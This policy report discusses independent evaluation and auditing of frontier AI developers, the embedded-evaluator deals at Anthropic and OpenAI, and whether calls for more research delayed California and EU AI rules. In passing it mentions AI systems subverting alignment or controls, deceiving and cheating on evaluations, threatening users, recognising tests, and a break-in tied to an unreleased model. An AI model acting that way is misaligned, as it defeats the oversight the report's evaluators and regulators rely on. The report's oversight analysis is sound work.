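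Developers have legitimate reasons to hold some of this back. The same probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues think that technical controls, confidentiality agreements and other safeguards from older industries can probably deal with these risks. One such control lets evaluators run certain internal analyses through an interface without holding the model's weights.

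Evaluators also need information and time. They can look for blind spots much more efficiently if they know what the developer has already tested and how its safeguards work. They often have very little time. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which left little time to fix a faulty test harness and rerun the tests.

Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three levels:

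| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

They believe these levels match the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU Code of Practice, which doesn't define the term in practical detail. The AI Office does not have to accept their reading. The levels would still be useful in a filing, because an official can learn much more from "AL1, four days" than from "tested by independent experts".

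An outsider who adds a new test usually contributes more than one who repeats an old one. In the running example, one clean result picked from three versions of a test left an 11% chance that the model was dangerous. If an outsider reruns the filed version and gets the same result, the chance stays at 11%, although the regulator can be more confident that the developer told the truth. If the outsider instead runs a different test with the same error rates and independent mistakes, a clean result lowers the chance to under 3%, and a flag raises it to 49%. The benefit is smaller when the tests share a weakness, such as being recognisable to the model as tests.

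Outside testing has also tended to come late. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these covered subjects including scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing only the final version could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use a model. Apollo wants to do embedded work, so it has an interest in this argument, but the break-in supports it.

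### Auditing the company

An auditor examines the organisation as well as its models. That can include how staff use a model before release, who can overrule a safety team, and whether a security rule described in a filing exists in practice. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors would choose their own measures and could widen their investigation if they found a problem.

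Audits differ in how much they rely on the company's word, so the proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels. At AAL-1, the peak of current practice, an auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company's risks. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

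Brundage and colleagues say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. If they are right, nobody can currently certify that a developer has not deceived its auditors, which limits what a regulator can conclude from even a very favourable audit. The many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose organisations could gain work from a demand for audits, but they had little to gain from admitting that the best audits are not yet possible.

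METR tried a limited version of this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of AI agents used inside these companies acting against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An outsider can't verify that statement, but METR would damage its reputation by making it falsely.

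Audits also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. For example, an audit of the controls on an AI agent should stop counting as current once the company gives that agent access to a new internal system.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In autumn 2026, both companies began letting evaluators work inside the companies. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from 15 October, describes three tiers of evaluators at Anthropic. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact parts of their work. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and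 access much like an employee's.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

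Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the removed material. Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Excluding architecture could matter for safety because a model's design can affect whether people can read its reasoning, as concerns about GPT-6 Astra showed.

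On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The team will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

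Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot with staff on site at OpenAI from early December. Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw reasoning. They can also see selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier runs, and OpenAI's safety cases, its written arguments that a system is acceptably safe.

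METR's assessment at OpenAI concerns the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for doing well on tasks. METR will set its own priorities within that run and can test versions of the model saved during training. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

| Evaluator and developer | What it assesses | Main limits |
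|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Attempts by models to subvert alignment or controls | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to and can redact confidential evidence |
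| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Selected evaluations; no published results on internal-only models |

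The restriction on Transluce's results seriously limits public evidence. The Hugging Face break-in mainly involved an unreleased model, and Transluce could not publish its findings about a model like that. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The AI Office could probably request it too.

### Did OpenAI keep its September promise?

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which Charnock co-wrote, describes such access as covering a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. OpenAI's November terms offer evaluators partial access to all three.

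Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's limits on talking to staff are even tighter. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, explains that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage someone who wanted to raise a concern without a manager finding out. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

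OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can use a process to get official statements about things they learn informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord.

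The critics are right that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. An ordinary OpenAI employee would not be limited to speaking with approved colleagues or have to request each new set of records. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reaches the same conclusion but still welcomes the programme, because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI hired them voluntarily. He accepts that the programme may satisfy the accord, which requires less than Altman promised.

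Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what is investigated. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.) Some of the controls it criticises are less suspicious than it suggests. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as any company would before giving outsiders access to its most valuable software. OpenAI also chooses which employees the evaluators may interview, which is harder to justify on those grounds because the evaluators have already agreed to protect confidential information.

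Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to what both companies promised. Anthropic compares less favorably if SecureBio is included, because SecureBio can't publish without permission. CNA reports that both companies at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open during negotiations. An evaluator with less bargaining power than METR might not have got the same terms.

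### Who pays, and who can say no?

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and workspace. Anthropic's evaluators should be independent of the company, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. These rules remove the most obvious reason for evaluators to please the developer.

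Other business ties can create the same problem. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. A regulator would want to know about the offer before treating Goodfire's favourable findings as those of a disinterested outsider. These ties don't make Goodfire's research unreliable, though, and refusing such a price suggests that its owners value their independence.

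Apollo has a different kind of tie, because it has worked with OpenAI on testing methods meant to prevent scheming. This gives its team a head start but may also make it slower to notice faults in methods it helped develop. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. OpenAI's published protocols have a section on conflicts of interest and such waiting periods.

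An unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for access. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish authority over the design of an evaluation from control of the computing power, data, funding and models it needs. They examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. The finding is partly a matter of definition, since they count being able to run and continue the tests as part of independence, but the distinction is still useful. For example, Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests.

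Transluce and OpenAI also plan a larger assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while hoping for better access next time. It has promised to disclose which requests OpenAI approved or refused and how those decisions affected its conclusions, which will help readers judge whether the prospect of more work softened the report.

Government testers can depend on others too. Adan and colleagues also studied three joint exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute contributed tasks and translations, but there is no record that it ran a model. The researchers cite the EU's AI Office as a participant that ran tests designed by others. Running such tests is useful practice, but an authority that wants to challenge a developer's choice of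 test must also be able to design one.

A developer's right to block a report does little to weaken a published report as evidence if the regulator knows the evaluation took place, because a missing report would suggest bad news. The right does much more damage if the developer can hire three evaluators without the regulator knowing and publish only a favourable report. That report is no better evidence than one clean result picked from three of the developer's own tests.

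Evaluators might also soften their findings to get permission to publish. If they reported half of all flags in the running example as clean results, a clean report on a single test would lower the chance of danger from 20% to about 14%, instead of to 5%. A regulator can't easily measure this pressure, but it can at least ask developers to announce every outside evaluation before it starts, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with some of theirs, and ask evaluators whether the developer had to approve the text.

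Redactions cause less harm when the evaluator can describe their effect. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know where the gap is, but not whether OpenAI was hiding a problem or protecting a trade secret.

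Developers also want time to respond before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems first. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that the company tested a model badly, since the model could reach the public before the report does. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter, which would somewhat limit the delay.

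### Is access evidence?

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a useful reminder for regulators reading a press release. Access lets an evaluator investigate, but until the evaluator reports its findings, the regulator knows only that the developer agreed to give access.

That agreement could itself be weak evidence, if a company with something to hide would be less willing to sign. But ITPro describes OpenAI as acting under political pressure, and California sued the company at about the same time over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. A company in that position has good reason to invite evaluators whether or not it expects them to find a problem. The agreement is even weaker evidence when the company can limit what the evaluators see.

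The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that outside evaluators with access can still produce flawed evidence. The three researchers had so much material and so little time that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' output was often missing key details, wrong or overconfident. The researchers' access was still valuable, because it let them produce a detailed public account of the incident that OpenAI alone might not have given.

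The embedded teams will have more time, but they are small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams who follow procedures established over decades.

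The arithmetic supports him if the goal is to read every transcript. OpenAI's simulation for Astra covered more than 54,000 coding tasks. At ten minutes per transcript, six people would need about nine months to read them all, more than twice as long as Apollo's whole pilot. They could read a random sample of 1,000 in under four working days. That sample would almost certainly include a problem that appeared in 1% of transcripts, but would have less than a 10% chance of including one that appeared in only one in 10,000.

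Six people can therefore check a developer's claims about common failures quite well, especially if they pick the sample themselves. To find rare failures, they need something to guide the search, such as automated monitors or a tip from an employee. So unrestricted conversations with staff are more valuable to a small team than another thousand transcripts, and they are the kind of access OpenAI has limited most.

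## Have calls for further research delayed rules?

Developers' tests leave many questions open, and outside evaluators have so far answered only some of them. Anyone who opposes a rule can point to that uncertainty and ask for more research first. They may be right, since a rule based on a bad measurement can do harm. But asking for research takes a company very little effort, and the company benefits if the rule is delayed.

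The argument for more research before regulation became prominent in 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. The publication Transformer reported a sudden rise in calls for "evidence-based policy", many of them from critics of the bill. The main reply was *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). It quotes a 2024 article in which 17 researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence of risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. It also quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted no new rules until researchers understood how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems.

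Bommasani's position is less cautious than that sentence suggests. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harm. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. They also want policy to produce evidence, for example by requiring developers to publish information about their models and setting up a system for reporting harm.

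Casper and colleagues object that the evidence is skewed before a regulator sees it. Companies disclose selectively. For example, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened users, in February 2023 and never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and the data may show no sign of a coming disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. By the method used earlier for clean trials, nine successes rule out only a failure rate above about 28%.

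Waiting may not improve the evidence. Casper and colleagues cite legal guidance warning companies that an opposing lawyer could show a jury an engineer's email reporting a design fault. A company that heeds this warning will have fewer written records of faults to disclose when asked for evidence.

### What the two sides agree on

*Pitfalls* distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a release. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not necessarily a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing information.

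Bommasani and colleagues recommend mostly the same process rules, including disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. So both sides would require developers to disclose more now and accept that a ban needs stronger evidence than a reporting requirement.

They differ more over how to treat open-ended calls for research. The 2024 article proposed four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks and research on how much risk AI adds in each category. Casper and colleagues fairly object that nobody could say when these had been reached, and that existing reports arguably meet them already. Transformer suggested judging the sincerity of people who ask for evidence by whether they will name the finding that should trigger a rule.

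Casper and colleagues are less convincing on costs. They call the downside of registering a model "practically negligible", but their list of 15 policies also includes independent risk assessments and letting courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers. Those could cost a developer much more than registration. They reply that the leading companies have already promised to do many of these things, but that doesn't address the costs to smaller companies that have made no such promises.

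### How good is the tobacco comparison?

*Pitfalls* prints three quotations with the subject removed and asks readers to guess who said them. In one, from 1965, a cancer doctor tells the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another comes from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and the third from a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change.

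The similarity between the quotations proves little, because a person who lacks evidence and a person who is hiding it are about equally likely to ask for more. To tell them apart, one needs to know what evidence each already had when they asked.

According to the history in the California report, studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. Yet in 1954 manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and they supported research organisations that would call for further studies. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product". The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, the year before the doctor asked Congress for evidence.

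The delay this caused is harder to measure. The first federal rule took effect in 1966, 12 years after the cancer society's study but only two years after the Surgeon General's report. It required one line on each packet, warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger one. A bill in South Dakota would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet, but weaker federal regulation overrode the states' efforts. Calls for research probably helped postpone the rule, and ordinary lobbying then made it weak.

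AI companies have publicly volunteered information about their products' risks, and tobacco companies volunteered nothing comparable. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A month later Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The science is also less settled for AI. By 1954 researchers could count smokers' deaths, while the most severe harms from AI lie in the future, and the best trial of AI help in a biology laboratory was too small to establish whether it works. A request for more research on AI is therefore more likely to be honest than the same request about tobacco was in 1965.

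The oil industry may be a closer match, because its critics were also warning about the future. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, according to the California report, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. The equivalent in AI would be a developer whose internal evaluations were much more alarming than its system cards. Casper and colleagues don't document such a case, and Bommasani and colleagues say they are not attributing the oil and tobacco companies' motives to AI developers.

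The comparison with tobacco is strongest on access to information. AI developers know more about their models than anyone else does, as the tobacco companies did about cigarettes, and they too have close ties to the researchers who study them. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 authors of the 2024 article had not disclosed positions at for-profit companies, including a vice-presidency at Meta. The five should have disclosed these positions, but the ties don't seem to have made all of them oppose regulation. Two of them, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the California report, which recommended more outside checking than the state's legislature was willing to enact.

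*Pitfalls* ends with a remark by S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, that demanding scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". In California, however, a governor who asked for research received a bill to sign within a year.

### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have required developers to have a safety plan, and the ability to shut a model down, before they began training it. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

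In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He also wanted a solution informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of where AI capabilities were heading, but did not say what finding would have persuaded him to sign.

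Casper and colleagues unfairly list Newsom among those who opposed the bill because the risks had not been observed. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, was angrier about the call for evidence, and in a statement from his office he rejected any suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis.

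Newsom was also under pressure from the technology industry, which had warned that the bill could drive AI companies out of the state and hinder innovation (Reuters, 2024). San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* describes "ferocious pushback" involving 165 companies and organisations.

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts, including Li, to lead the work that became the California report. Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in February 2025 without waiting for their report, and said he was closely monitoring the group's work, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. The experts published a draft in March and the final report on 17 June. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

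The table compares the two bills, using the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The largest, by computing power and cost | Kept a computing threshold and added a revenue threshold for the heaviest duties |
| Safety plan | Required before training | Kept as a published framework, with no duty before training |
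| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Ban on release where the risk is unreasonable | Yes | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Every year | Dropped |
| New state board for frontier models | Yes | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Kept, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Published report for each new model | No | Added |
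| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53 still selects models by size, regardless of whether anyone uses them in a high-risk setting, which is the fault Newsom described at greatest length. Its revenue threshold limits the heaviest duties to fewer developers. He may have had good reason to accept that fault the second time, because a poorly aimed reporting duty does much less damage than a poorly aimed ban. SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend updates every year, which partly answers his demand that the rules keep pace with the technology. The biggest difference between the bill he vetoed and the one he signed is how much they require of developers.

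### Did the research cause the delay?

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 delayed regulation by a year, but the research he requested probably did not add to the delay. The legislature could not pass a replacement until its next session, and it sends most of its bills to the governor at the end of the summer. The experts finished in time for the 2025 bill, SB 53. If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 without asking for research, SB 53 would hardly have become law any sooner, and it might not have become law at all. He may still have requested the research to make a veto he had already decided on easier to defend, but we can't tell from his message whether he did.

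The research strengthened the case for a law. The California report found that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks had grown since the veto. Much of the evidence it cited came from developers' own evaluations, including the two warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned above. These results could not show how likely a catastrophe was, but they made it harder to argue that there was nothing to report. This is one of the clearest cases of developer-run evaluations helping a government decide to regulate.

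The report also improved the bill, though some of the improvements didn't last. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed amendments, based on the report's recommendations, that would have made developers publish the capability thresholds they use and, from 2030, undergo annual audits of whether they follow their own safety plans. The late start was meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. Legislators then removed the audits, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* judged that enforcement had become "more 'trust' than 'verify'".

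The experts also recommended whistleblower protection for all employees, contractors and third parties. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that SB 53 set a much higher threshold for protection after bargaining with industry in the final weeks. On both points, the negotiations produced a weaker rule than the research supported. In a statement released by the Office of the Governor of California, the three experts said only that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

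### Why did the EU postpone its high-risk duties?

The AI Office began enforcing the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models in August 2026, as planned. The Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device, were due to apply from the same date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. People whose job or credit applications go through a stand-alone system will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

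Missing standards were a large part of the official explanation for the delay. European bodies had not finished the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, which are agreed technical methods that a company can follow to show it complies with the law. This differs from saying that the risks need more research, but both arguments delay the rule until technical work is finished, and that work may take longer than anyone expects.

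In its proposal of November 2025, the European Commission listed not only the missing standards but also delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that assess whether products comply. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, considers the delay in appointing authorities the bigger problem, because standards are voluntary and a company can show compliance in other ways, whereas the Act can't work without somebody to enforce it. She is right about the law, but in practice a small company without a standard would have to devise its own proof and hope that an official accepted it.

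One way to test the official explanation is to compare the Commission's proposal with the final law. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the Commission wanted the duties to apply to stand-alone systems six months after it confirmed that standards or other adequate tools were available, and in any case no later than December 2027. For products, the duties would apply 12 months after that confirmation, and no later than August 2028. The final law removed the link to standards and set December 2027 and August 2028 as fixed dates.

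If the standards for stand-alone systems are ready on 1 January 2027, the duties would have started in early July under the proposal, but under the law they start in December. The missing standards can't explain the last five months of the delay. They can explain all of it only if the standards aren't ready until about June 2027.

CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, had asked for these two fixed dates. Its lobbying may not be why they were chosen, since fixed dates also let companies and authorities plan. The telecommunications groups Connect Europe and GSMA instead asked for a full year after the standards were in place, and SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the date to depend on standards and official guidance. Non-governmental organisations and members of the public who answered the Commission's consultation disputed the need to change the timetable.

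The EU was also trying to reduce regulation in general, an aim the Commission had set out in February 2025. The Draghi report on European competitiveness had criticised the burden of EU rules. The Commission estimated that its changes to the AI Act would save businesses and authorities up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of this, €222.75 million, came from ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, a change unrelated to the missing standards. The new timetable accounted for between €68 million and €204 million.

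The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment of the proposal, because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". Its call for evidence lasted four weeks, and it published the proposal five weeks later. This was oddly little preparation for a proposal to postpone duties, given that the reason for postponing them was a lack of technical groundwork.

Missing standards and unprepared authorities justified some delay and probably account for most of it. Pressure to cut costs better explains why the EU weakened other duties at the same time, and may have contributed to the choice of fixed dates. The delay could still improve the rules in practice by getting companies and authorities to use the same tested methods, but only if the standards are finished before the new dates.

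### What did companies ask for in consultations?

The argument about missing standards is older than the EU's postponement. *Required Evaluations* (2024), by the American agency NTIA, summarises comments collected in 2023. HRPA, commenting on AI in employment, opposed compulsory outside audits because mature, accepted standards for measuring bias did not yet exist. TechNet, a technology trade group, called such audits premature. NTIA replied that requiring evaluations, where they are warranted, encourages people to develop better methods. That seems right, because few firms will invest in becoming AI auditors while nobody has to hire one.

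Many of the objections were about cost or who would do the assessment, not the state of the science. The US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars. That is a serious expense for a small business, but for a developer that has spent $100 million on computing, a $500,000 audit adds 0.5% to that cost. The Business Roundtable and the Developers Alliance wanted companies to assess themselves. More research would not resolve these objections, so a regulator should ask whether a company would accept the rule if further research supported it.

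In 2023, OpenAI told NTIA that voluntary commitments should suffice on issues such as testing before release. In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, it called for mandatory national rules and backed the FRONTIER Act, the bill on embedded evaluators. This is a large shift but not a complete reversal, since the earlier comment covered only some issues. Anthropic has changed less, since it already wanted mandatory testing in 2023. It endorsed SB 53 in 2025.

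OpenAI may have changed its mind because of what its own models did, or because it expected regulation and wanted to influence it. Its reasons matter less to a legislator than the content of the rule it supports. A national law could extend outside checks to states that have none, or it could replace stronger state laws with something weaker, as happened with the one-line warning on cigarettes.

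## When is it worth waiting for better evidence?

A regulator can assess a call for more research without deciding whether the people making it are sincere. Waiting for a study can improve a decision only if some possible result would change it. In that case, waiting is worthwhile when the expected benefit of a better choice exceeds the harm that happens in the meantime.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a certain harm from AI is real, and that if real, it would cost society 100 in total. A rule that costs 10 would prevent whatever part of the harm has not yet happened. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 20, so adopting the rule now is better.

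The regulator could also wait for a study. Suppose the study always gives the right answer, but if the harm is real, it causes a loss of 30 before the study ends. There is then a 20% chance that society loses 40 (30 from the harm and 10 from the rule) and an 80% chance that it loses nothing. The expected loss is 8, so waiting is slightly better than acting now. If the same answer were available today, the regulator would impose the rule only when it was needed, and the expected loss would be 2, which is 6 less than with the delay.

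Now suppose the study never raises a false alarm but detects a real harm only half the time. There is a 10% chance that the harm is real and the study detects it, which costs 40, and a 10% chance that the harm is real and the study misses it, which costs the full 100. The expected cost of waiting rises to 14. Waiting is better than acting now only if the study detects a real harm more than 83% of the time.

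The weaker study would be useless even if it were free and instant, because its result would not change the regulator's decision. A clean result would lower the chance that the harm is real from 20% to about 11%, so the expected harm would be about 11. That is still more than the rule's cost of 10, so the regulator should adopt the rule anyway.

Tests of AI models can easily be this weak. In the earlier example of selective filing, a test that caught 80% of dangerous models caught only 51% when the developer could run three versions and file the best result. Poor test methods make waiting less useful, though people often cite them as a reason to wait. Waiting for research that improves the methods could be worth more, but it would probably take longer and allow more harm in the meantime.

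The example assumes that the study is free, that the rule works perfectly and costs 10 no matter when it starts, and that the regulator acts as soon as the results arrive. The table varies only the cost of the rule.

| Cost of the rule | Act now | Wait for a perfect study | Wait for a study that detects half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6.4 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| 15 | 15 | 9 | 14.5 |
| 25 | 25 | 11 | 15.5 |

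It is worth waiting for even a weak study when a rule is expensive, but a cheap rule is worth adopting at once, even if a perfect study is on the way. At a cost of 25, adopting the rule now is worse than ignoring the risk.

Nobody knows the true chance of most AI harms, but the regulator may not need an exact figure. With a rule that costs 10, waiting for the perfect study is better than acting now if the chance of harm is below 25%. Waiting for the weaker study is better only if the chance is below about 14%.

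### When a step cannot be undone

Economists have a more general argument for waiting, which goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and was also published by Claude Henry that year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it as a choice between preserving and developing a piece of land. Development is permanent, and the owner will know more about the land's value later. Preserving the land now keeps both choices open.

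OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, applies this to a forest. Keeping the forest forever is worth 320 if it turns out to be very valuable, for example because of genetic information in its species, and 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it today is worth 200, and keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. Suppose the forest is equally likely to be valuable or not. Keeping it forever is then worth 190 on average, so an owner who had to make a final choice today would clear it. But an owner who can wait to find out can keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one, which is worth 230 on average.

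Fisher's formula for the value of this flexibility is:

option value = E[max(a, b)] − max(E[a], E[b])

Here a and b are the payoffs from keeping the forest and from clearing it later, and E is the average over what the owner might learn. In the example, the option value is 230 − 190 = 40. It can't be negative, since an owner who learns more can still make the choice they would have made anyway.

Fisher and the OECD both stress that waiting has this value only if the decision-maker learns something. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever the owner did. That assumption often fails for AI because developers produce much of the evidence, and a regulator who waits without requiring them to share it may know little more in two years. Some evidence also appears only when people use a model, which is a reason to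 release it first to a few customers through the developer's own servers, where the developer can still withdraw it.

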